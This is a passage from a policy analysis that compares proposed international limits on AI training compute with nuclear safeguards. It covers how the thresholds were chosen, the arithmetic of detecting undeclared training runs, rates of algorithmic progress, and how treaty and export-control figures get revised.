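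The technical body could make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. These exceptions depend on purpose, so inspectors would have to check that a "medical" model was not also a general one. For everything else, the draft avoids questions of purpose by having the parties assume that a developer who breaks the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. Nuclear inspectors similarly don't have to establish the purpose of a diversion, because INFCIRC/153 covers diversion to "purposes unknown" as well as to weapons.

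The last main threshold applies to hardware and would require any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. The later draft adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes to make it harder to spread illegal training over many small sites. This matters for chips like the H20, which has a lot of memory for its speed. Under the computing power limit alone, an owner could keep 106 H20s outside monitoring. Each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so the memory limit reduces that number to 13.

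### Why 10<sup>24</sup>

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why MIRI chose compute thresholds. Its team would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but developers learn a model's capabilities only after training, when it may be too late. Compute roughly tracks capability, and developers can estimate how much they will use before training starts.

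The team then had to choose a limit without knowing how much compute a dangerous model needs, so it started from existing models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The team did not consider these models, or even the much larger frontier models of 2025, dangerous in the relevant sense. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is a little below the compute used to train the first two and far below that used for the frontier models.

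MIRI acknowledges that adopting this limit would be "taking a gamble" that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement starts. Inspectors would not monitor training at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so there would be a second gamble that illegal research had not made even that amount sufficient.

The main argument for a low limit is that people may lose everything if the limit is too high, but would lose only useful AI if it is too low. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake. The argument is strong for anyone who agrees that the danger is real. Someone who doubts it, or who expects AI to save many lives, will see a large and certain loss in exchange for protection from something that may not happen. That disagreement probably explains more of the gap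 between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> than any technical question about compute.

Even on MIRI's assumptions, the safety margin is small. Its team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and suspects the true rate is higher. It also expected the agreement to take effect one to two years later. After two years at the estimated rate, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> at the start, more compute than either DeepSeek-V3 or gpt-oss-120B used. The draft would restrict research into better methods, but only once it was in force.

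MIRI gave little weight to ease of monitoring. It acknowledges that 100,000 chips doing a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips doing one of 10<sup>24</sup>, and that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. By its calculation, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. (That assumes 8-bit arithmetic and half of peak speed.)

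### Where the figures came from

| Figure | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Existing models | Matched the most capable technology of 2023 |
| EU, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Existing models, convenience | Typical of commercial models with about a billion parameters |
| EU, one third for modifications | Judgement | Commission expects a change this large to alter the model significantly |
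| California and New York, 10<sup>26</sup> | Probably existing models | Above any known model when it first appeared in American policy |
| Scher, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Existing models | Below models that seemed safe, as a margin |
| Scher, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for post-training | Not explained | Meant to prevent large changes to released models |
| Scher, 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Existing models, convenience | Smaller models seemed harmless, and hobbyists won't cross it by accident |
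| Scher, 16 H100s | Convenience, verification | Few individuals own that many, and smaller clusters are even harder to find |

The EU's main compute threshold already faces calls for revision because it reflects old technology. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission included a review in its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but had not committed to a change by April.

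The Commission explained how it chose the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP threshold. It listed eight example models, which had taken between 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. Its examples during consultation had included several smaller models, but it dropped these because academics and non-profit groups had built them only for research. It then changed the threshold. The choice of examples therefore helped determine the threshold, and the Commission based that choice partly on whom the law should cover.

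President Biden's executive order on AI had already set a reporting requirement at 10<sup>26</sup> in October 2023, with the same wording as California's law about "integer or floating-point operations". The order included no calculation for the figure, and California's legislators probably took the figure from the order.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the other three proposals' figures without the reasoning behind them. Miotti and Aguirre would require a licence at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is also the EU's threshold, so they may have borrowed it.

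No AI compute threshold with a known basis comes from an estimate of how much compute a dangerous capability needs. The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, comes from an estimate of what one explosive device requires, and even the critics who wanted 1 kilogram were arguing about the same physical quantity. Most of the AI thresholds were set a little below the compute used for the largest models already trained without disaster.

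The cut-offs in the first trigger list are a closer nuclear match. The drafters justified them in roughly the way that MIRI justifies not restricting runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, because smaller amounts seemed not to matter. The Zangger Committee later lowered some of those cut-offs, so a threshold that starts with a weak basis can still be corrected.

### What the drafts borrow from nuclear agreements

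Scher and colleagues often cite nuclear agreements, mainly as models for institutions and procedures. They based their preamble on the NPT's and their executive council on the IAEA's board. They suggest that Taiwan, which makes most AI chips but could not easily sign, might accept inspections through a side agreement, as it does for its nuclear plants. They also note that the NPT left the details of inspection to later agreements, and expect that a real AI treaty might leave their numbers to later agreements too.

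For the training limits, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 rather than the significant quantity or the trigger lists. The treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. It shows that rivals can agree on a number, but it took effect only in 1990, after the two sides had settled on better ways to measure each other's explosions. The proposal by Baker, Kulp and colleagues borrows more directly from IAEA safeguards for its verification framework and leaves the compute limit open.

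Diplomats have not yet taken up any of these figures. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, while the US government opposes international regulation. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These subjects do not include a limit on training compute, although any rule on disclosure or independent checks would need some way to decide which models it covers.

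## Calculating a significant quantity of compute

A treaty that prohibits training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP sets a limit for developers. Inspectors would also need to know the smallest amount of undeclared computation they should be able to detect. This amount would be the compute equivalent of the significant quantity (SQ) for nuclear material, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. No treaty defines one yet, but simple arithmetic gives a fair idea of what detecting it would require.

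### Why the detection goal belongs below the limit

Any diversion of plutonium is a breach, so the detection goal is above the legal limit. A compute treaty would need a detection goal below its legal limit. Negotiators would set that limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP because it is the most they could safely allow, so inspectors who can detect only a full 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP will find the run when the model is finished. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) says that detection after a developer has trained and copied a model provides "information, not a warning".

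A developer can also save a half-trained model and continue training it elsewhere, so two undeclared runs of 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP could produce one prohibited model. MIRI's separate limit for post-training is only 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

Suppose the goal is half the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. MIRI's draft requires developers to declare any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so an undeclared run of this size would already be illegal, and inspectors could act before it reached the limit.

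Choosing half is a judgement, and someone more worried about secret training could argue for a tenth. Daley asks how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. The IAEA's advisers had to answer almost the same questions in the 1970s. Technical evidence narrows the range of possible answers but doesn't determine which to choose. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. According to Daley, each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty that governments signed that year did not cover underground tests.

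### Seventy-nine chip-years

On H100s running at 40 percent of their peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a run at the limit takes:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{9}\ \text{chip-seconds} \approx 79\ \text{chip-years}$$

The time depends on how many chips share the work:

| H100s | Time to reach the limit | Time to reach half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2.5 years |
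| 100 | 289 days | 145 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 14 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 35 hours |
| 1.5 million | 28 minutes | 14 minutes |

MIRI's figure of two years for 16 chips assumes that they work about two and a half times as fast. The last row gives the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre. The figure comes from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. No real run would use that many chips efficiently for half an hour, but the centre clearly has room for a prohibited run among its ordinary work.

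Nuclear inspectors distinguish abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a whole significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it accumulates one gradually. For compute, a run on 10,000 chips is analogous to abrupt diversion, and a run on 16 chips to protracted diversion.

A state that steals plutonium metal still needs an estimated seven to ten days of conversion time to make weapon components, but a trained model can be copied as soon as the run ends, so inspectors have only the run itself to detect a violation. If they follow the IAEA's approach and match the detection time to the time available, a known site with 16 chips needs only a yearly visit, one with 1,000 needs a visit every two weeks, and one with 10,000 needs permanent instruments. Baker and colleagues describe several kinds of instruments, including devices that record the data passing between chips and sensors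 that measure power use, but they note that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies.

### Balancing the books at a declared site

The owner of a large declared data centre might use part of it for an undeclared run. Inspectors could compare the total work the chips did with the total the owner declared, as they do with plutonium at a reprocessing plant. The IAEA formula that Marvin Miller applied to the plant at Rokkasho gives the smallest discrepancy they could reliably detect. At 40 percent of peak, 1.5 million H100s perform about 1.9 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP a year. With an error of 1 percent:

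$$3.29 \times 0.01 \times 1.9 \times 10^{28} \approx 6 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is about 600 times the limit. At Rokkasho, the same formula gave a little over 30 significant quantities. Inspectors using the same instruments would have to balance the accounts every seven hours to detect 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. An owner who took slightly less than that in each period might still go undetected.

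Compute totals won't be enough at the largest sites, so inspectors will also have to check what the chips were computing. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning parts of the declared work on a trusted cluster to see whether the results match. This makes compute easier to verify than plutonium in one respect, because nobody can repeat last month's reprocessing to check the operator's figures.

### Finding a hidden site

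For a site that nobody has declared, the detection goal becomes a number of chips. If inspectors typically need 90 days to find a hidden cluster, and want to find it before it has done 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, they have to be able to find one with about 160 chips:

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{23}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 90 \times 86{,}400} \approx 160$$

If they can do it in 30 days, the figure rises to about 480. Both figures are far below the number of chips in the smallest data centres that satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that. A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish the run in under three days. The IAEA accepted goals of up to five SQs at a few difficult plants, but here the gap is a factor of about 60.

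Sales records may be more useful than satellites for tracing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of them traced to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. If those were all H100s, they would be enough for more than 12,000 prohibited runs a year. Nobody has evidence that the owners are hiding them, and many probably belong to small companies, but a treaty would have to account for nearly all of them for the detection goal to be meaningful.

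### Adding unlike computations

Inspectors would also need a counterpart to the effective kilogram, so that they could add up different kinds of compute, beginning with the chips.

The H100-equivalent works reasonably well for training. By processing speed, Nvidia's H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, so 1,000 count as 150. For running a finished model, though, the H20's faster memory may make 1,000 of them equivalent to at least 1,000 H100s. A treaty that covered both training and use would need two conversion factors for the same chip.

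Numerical precision raises a similar difficulty. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. If the treaty counts every operation equally, a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit reaches the limit in half the time, and inspectors have half as long to notice. If it instead multiplies each operation by its bit length, as the American export rules do for chips, the developer can do twice as many 8-bit operations before reaching the limit. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic, so it apparently can train models almost as well as 16-bit, which would make this rule a loophole.

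The harder choices concern what the operations are for. MIRI's separate limit for post-training is a tenth of its main limit, which amounts to a weight of ten:

$$\text{weighted compute} = \text{pretraining} + 10 \times \text{post-training}$$

If post-training compute is given a weight of ten, a developer who uses 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on pretraining and 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> on post-training has a weighted total of 9 × 10<sup>23</sup>, just under the limit. (MIRI doesn't propose adding the two this way.) Ten is a plausible average weight. A survey in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes an estimate that single post-training techniques usually gave the same benefit as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times. But post-training that only changes a chatbot's tone adds almost no capability, so a weight of ten would greatly overstate its effect.

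Compute for reinforcement learning is hard to count because the model generates many attempts at each task for the developer to train on, and commercial chatbots also generate text. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to write 5 trillion tokens. Counting all generation would put a popular chatbot over the limit even without any training, while excluding it would leave out much of the compute used in reinforcement learning. Inspectors would have to find out whether the generated text was used for training.

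The same problem arises when one model produces training data for another. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance using 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Developers usually report only the smaller model's compute. Counting the teacher's compute as well would raise DistilBERT's figure from 3 to 103 percent, which seems fair for the first student model. Counting all of it again for the tenth student seems less fair, and if the teacher predates the treaty, it may not be fair to count any of it.

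AI researchers already have a unit that resembles the effective kilogram. "Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. The gain weights compute as the square of enrichment weights uranium. A laboratory can measure enrichment from a sample, but researchers estimate the efficiency gain from experiments, and it can change with the size of the run. In one experiment from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Epoch AI describes, switching from an older design to a modern Transformer (the design behind today's language models) made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that is worth a factor of 2 in a small run and 1,000 in a very large one, so no single weight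 could describe it.

### How fast the dangerous amount falls

Estimates of how fast better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then used a few model families to estimate how much capability increases with compute, and attributed the remaining improvement to algorithmic progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured algorithmic progress more directly. It tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of capability, and calculated how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025.

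Other estimates concern the cost of running a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about a factor of three to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates, giving priority to one for running models.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly improvement | Range |
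|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2×–50× |
| MIRI, measured | Catching up with earlier models | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted mean) | 2× to 30,000× at single capability levels |
| MIRI, overall view | Catching up with earlier models | 20× | 2×–200× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10× | 2×–50× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running models | 3× | Not given |
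| Tadepalli | Mainly running models | 2.5× | 1.5×–7.5× |

Catch-up progress matters most for a treaty limit, because the worry is that a developer will reach a known capability with less compute. MIRI's estimate of 60× per year is probably too high. Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that such widely spread results suggest an unreliable method, and that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks. When MIRI's researcher left out two models that Shah had questioned, the weighted mean fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The two disagreed less about the near future. For the year to September 2026, the researcher forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model. Shah forecast about 13-fold, but warned that this measure would overstate the underlying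 progress.

Every method that compares training runs depends on estimates of training compute, so better data would help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that these estimates are uncertain for models since 2024.

To hold capability constant, negotiators would have to divide the limit by the yearly improvement every year. After three years, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP becomes:

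| Yearly improvement | Limit after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 67 days |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 8 days |
| 10× | 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 43 hours |
| 20× | 1.25 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | 5 hours |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | 12 minutes |

At 6× or more, the limit drops below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts under MIRI's draft. MIRI estimates that a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run costs around $1 million, and Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar rises 49 percent a year. At 10×, the same capability would cost about $300 after three years, so money would not be an obstacle either.

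The bottom rows are hard to believe. OpenAI's GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page in 2019, took about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, and a run a tenth that size could probably never match a model like DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its own best guess, which would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 although their designs are fairly similar. It suspects that much of the gain came from better data. A high rate may therefore hold for a year or two but not for three.

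A treaty might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help more in larger runs. If that is right, some of the apparently steady progress came from developers using more compute, and a cap would stop that part. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. But the first result extrapolates from experiments of at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to runs 100,000 times as large, and neither is much evidence about gains from better data.

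Progress could also speed up if AI takes over more of the research. In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress accelerated without extra chips or researchers. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability and says the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty.

Plutonium doesn't have this problem because its physical properties are the same as in 1945, and only the skill of designers has changed. Even the IAEA's harshest critics in 1994 asked for only an eightfold cut in the significant quantity. The compute limit would have to fall by a factor of 27 in three years, even at the lowest rate in the table above.

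### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that AI can be controlled through its chips, which are physical, scarce and countable. The argument is a reply to critics of the nuclear comparison, who often say that AI is too diffuse to control because it consists of ideas and software that anybody can pass on. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The reply is good for the largest training runs, which only a handful of companies can afford, but much weaker at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, where 1,000 chips are enough. Belfield also accepts that big algorithmic improvements would undermine the case. Concentrated manufacturing still lets governments track new chips, but it doesn't help them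 find chips already sold.

A more serious difference is that models can be copied. A state that gives up 8 kilograms of plutonium no longer has them, but a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can be in any number of places at once. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the best downloadable models take up about one terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive, and that a government could probably never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that governments have to prevent dangerous models from being trained. That supports a low detection goal, since training that is discovered too late can't be undone. But a compute SQ would not cover a country that steals or downloads a model, because doing so uses no training compute.

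Others object that the danger depends on what people do with a model. The same is true of uranium, but reactor fuel must be enriched further before it can be used in a weapon, which gives inspectors another chance to catch misuse. A model that helps a chemist may help a poisoner without being modified. Daley places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Defenders of a compute limit can answer that inspectors don't need to know the purpose of an undeclared run. This works for enforcement, but it prohibits many harmless models and leaves misuse of permitted models to other laws.

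The hardest objection to answer may be about inference, the running of a finished model. Models can now solve harder problems by working on them for longer, which adds capability without a new training run. Barnett replies that if a dangerous result takes a great deal of inference, it will also take a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. This reply may not hold for long. By Barnett's own account, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and if a dangerous model ever exists, inspectors will have to monitor clusters that small too.

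Monitoring at that level would also expose much more of what governments and companies want to keep secret. Daley argues that records of chip use could reveal how a laboratory schedules its experiments or how fast a country can mobilise its computers, and that AI makes such inferences easier. A government that fears this exposure will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads its rivals to ask for more access. Daley suggests designing instruments that reveal as little as possible beyond whether the owner complied, and letting the owner check what the instruments recorded. Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether this could work against a determined intelligence service.

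## How nuclear figures and compute thresholds are revised

If better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a dangerous model, someone must have the power to lower the treaty's limit. Nuclear suppliers have been revising their lists since the 1970s, and their record gives some idea of how fast governments can change a technical figure by consensus.

### How suppliers change a list

Governments have never amended the NPT. Instead, they have changed the lists, which are separate documents. The NSG also keeps its technical entries in annexes, apart from its conditions of supply, so its members can change a value for carbon fibre without renegotiating who must accept inspections.

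The group has very little formal structure, according to its own account, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026. All 48 governments have to agree to every decision. They meet once a year in a plenary, and a Consultative Group discusses proposals in between. The group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes documents and keeps the official record, the United States runs the information-sharing system, and Germany hosts the website.

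A Technical Experts Group has also advised the Consultative Group since 2013. The Consultative Group can ask it whether to add or delete an entry, whether a parameter is obsolete, and whether the lists take account of new technology. The experts work only on questions the Consultative Group refers to them and can only make recommendations.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group posts the agreed changes on its website after each yearly plenary. Every three years it sends them to the IAEA for official publication, most recently on 21 April 2026. Each government decides whether to act on the website post or wait for the IAEA's version.

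That choice can leave members applying different controls for a long time. The EU's November 2024 update included the NSG's 2023 correction to the carbon-fibre tube entry, but a government that waited for the IAEA would not have started adopting it until April 2026. A tube could therefore need a licence in one member country but not in another for at least 17 months.

### From 54 amendments to one

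The NSG was inactive between 1978 and 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place. Outside pressure to resume work came at the 1990 NPT review conference, where a committee urged suppliers to require full-scope safeguards and to coordinate controls on items that Article III.2 does not mention, such as tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The group acted on both points in 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq.

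The largest technical revision began in 2010 without such a crisis, when the members ordered a "fundamental review" of both lists to keep up with technology. Experts met regularly for three years, and the 2013 plenary completed the review with 54 amendments. This is probably the best evidence that a large group can revise a long technical list by consensus if it sets aside the time.

Revisions are usually much smaller. In its presentation to the 2026 NPT review conference, the NSG listed one change from its 2025 plenary, to the entry for turboexpanders, which cool a gas by letting it expand through a turbine. The members lowered the entry's outlet temperature range to match the machines' actual operating temperatures and added helium to the gases covered.

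The Zangger Committee also revises its list slowly. It published its latest consolidated list, INFCIRC/209/Rev.6, on 21 November 2025, according to a newsletter from the University of Liège (2025). The first revision dates from November 1990, so consolidated revisions have appeared about every seven years. The committee has 39 members and describes itself as a "faithful interpreter" of Article III.2, a role that doesn't seem to require quick revisions.

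Slow revision does limited harm when the figures describe things that hardly change, such as the parts of a centrifuge or the properties of plutonium. When commercial technology such as oscilloscopes improved quickly, outdated values mostly created extra paperwork for exporters.

### When one member says no

Russia belongs to the NSG and to two other groups that decide by consensus, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Missile Technology Control Regime. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) described all three as "under significant pressure" because Russia was reportedly hampering new controls. Russia is not in the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons.

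It is hard to tell how badly this has affected the nuclear lists, because the NSG's meetings are confidential and the White Paper relied partly on congressional testimony for its account of the vetoes. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in June 2026 that Russia was vetoing new list items in all three groups, but its examples of major proposals that failed, on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (3D printing), came from Wassenaar. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which covers 2025, found that the groups could still make "incremental updates", a description that fits the turboexpander change.

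The vetoes left the EU with a legal problem, because the Commission can update the EU's dual-use list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the international groups or through treaties. In early 2024 it said that, with narrow exceptions, the EU had no power to adopt its own uniform export controls. Several member states had meanwhile adopted national controls. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and notes that their lists could differ in wording and coverage.

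On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission treated these commitments as enough, even though Wassenaar itself had not adopted the items. The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributed the small number of changes agreed in 2024 to "the behaviour of Russia".

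The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had two months to object. The new list took effect on 15 November 2025, just under six months after the member states' notice. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) lists the additions, which include quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips.

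Britain followed in December. According to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025), it moved 17 of its national entries into a new "500 series" that matches the EU's and added six more. One of the 17 covers chips suited to AI training, so Britain and the EU now share an entry for these chips that no international group has adopted. Britain had a practical reason to match the EU, because EU controls apply directly in Northern Ireland.

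Other countries have done similar things:

- The United States set up a framework in September 2024 for controls agreed with allies outside the formal groups, as Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) describes.
- New Zealand added national controls in October 2025 and more in July 2026, the second time on materials and electronics, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Update to the New Zealand Strategic Goods List, July 2026* (2026).
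- The EU repeated the exercise in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update combined decisions by three of the groups with further commitments by member states. It took effect on 20 November, according to the trade software company AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

A veto delayed these controls but did not prevent them. SIPRI points out that Wassenaar was still useful for working out the technical details. It also warns that controls adopted outside the groups disrupt their shared work on evaluating technology and exchanging information, and that trust suffers when governments use export controls to win trade concessions.

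Exporters can deny a buyer some goods without Russia's consent, as long as they make most of those goods themselves. A compute treaty couldn't rely on the same workaround, because if most parties adopt a lower training limit and one refuses, that party can go on training at the old limit. The others could stop selling it chips, but that would hurt it only if it didn't already have enough and couldn't make its own.

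### What a three-year cycle would cost

Suppose that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, which is towards the low end of the published estimates. Over one of the NSG's three-year cycles the change is:

$$3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$$

Just before the revision, a legal run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when the parties set the limit. If national laws then took another 17 months to follow, as they did for carbon-fibre tubes, this 27-fold gain would grow by a factor of 4.7, to nearly 130-fold.

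| Time between revisions | Nuclear or export-control example | Drift at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | EU additions of 2025, from notice to effect | 1.7× |
| 1 year | NSG changes posted after each plenary | 3× |
| 3 years | NSG changes published by the IAEA | 27× |
| 7 years | Average gap between consolidated Zangger revisions | About 2,200× |
| 13 years | NSG inactivity, 1978–1991 | About 1.6 million× |

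Nuclear suppliers could tolerate a pause in revising their lists, but the last two rows show why the same pause would make a compute limit meaningless. The rows aren't forecasts, since nobody knows whether progress could continue at that rate for so long.

Negotiators could allow for the drift by setting a lower initial limit. To stay safe until the end of a three-year cycle, the limit would have to start at 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>24</sup>, which would prohibit many harmless runs in the first two years. With yearly revisions that took effect at once, it could start at 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, so frequent revision benefits developers as well as the people worried about them.

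### Who can change the AI figures

The EU has the most developed update clause. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The Commission's similar power over the dual-use list shows that such a procedure can produce yearly updates. The Commission used that power seven times between September 2021 and December 2025, six of them to update the list.

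But the clause doesn't settle which way the AI threshold should move. Its stated aim is for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". As companies train larger models, a threshold meant to pick out the most advanced ones should rise, and France and Germany have wanted a higher one. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a smaller training run can now produce the same capability. A treaty limit meant to keep a particular capability out of reach would therefore have to fall, even if the largest companies kept training larger models.

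California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, including the one with the 10<sup>26</sup> figure. The department can't change them itself, so the legislature would have to pass a bill. New York's act creates an oversight office, but the compute figure is also in the statute, so changing it presumably takes a new law too.

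Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave adjustments to its technical body, subject to a veto by the United States or China. A change could be quick if both countries agreed, but either could block it indefinitely. Miotti and colleagues also expect an international regulator to lower their thresholds as algorithms improve.

| Figures | Who changes them | Who can stop a change |
|---|---|---|
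| NSG lists | 48 governments by consensus | Any member |
| Significant quantities | IAEA, on expert advice | Member states, in practice |
| EU dual-use list | European Commission | Parliament or Council, within two months |
| EU AI threshold | European Commission | Parliament or Council, within three to six months |
| California's AI threshold | State legislature, after a yearly recommendation | Either house, or the governor unless overridden |
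| American chip export limits | Bureau of Industry and Security | No foreign government |
| Scher and colleagues' limits | Technical body | United States or China |

### Choosing a revision rule

A large advantage of consensus is that governments are more likely to apply a figure they accepted themselves. The review of 2010–2013 supports using it, though the Wassenaar vetoes are a warning. Consensus also protects less against loosening than it appears to. In September 2008 the NSG agreed to allow nuclear trade with India, which is outside the NPT and has no full-scope safeguards. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and other governments had resisted but gave way under heavy American pressure. If a major AI power wanted a compute limit raised, a small country might find it just as hard to keep refusing.

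Majority voting would stop a single government from blocking a change, but it wouldn't ensure that an outvoted government cooperates. The IAEA's board can decide by vote, and in February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran responded by ending its voluntary cooperation with the agency's wider inspections. An AI treaty would face the same risk if its members outvoted a country with a large share of the world's chips.

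That is presumably why Scher and colleagues would give the two leading powers a veto. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 similarly requires an amendment to win a majority that includes the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (now Russia). In 1991 many of the treaty's parties wanted to extend the ban to underground tests, but the United States and Britain opposed the amendment, and it failed.

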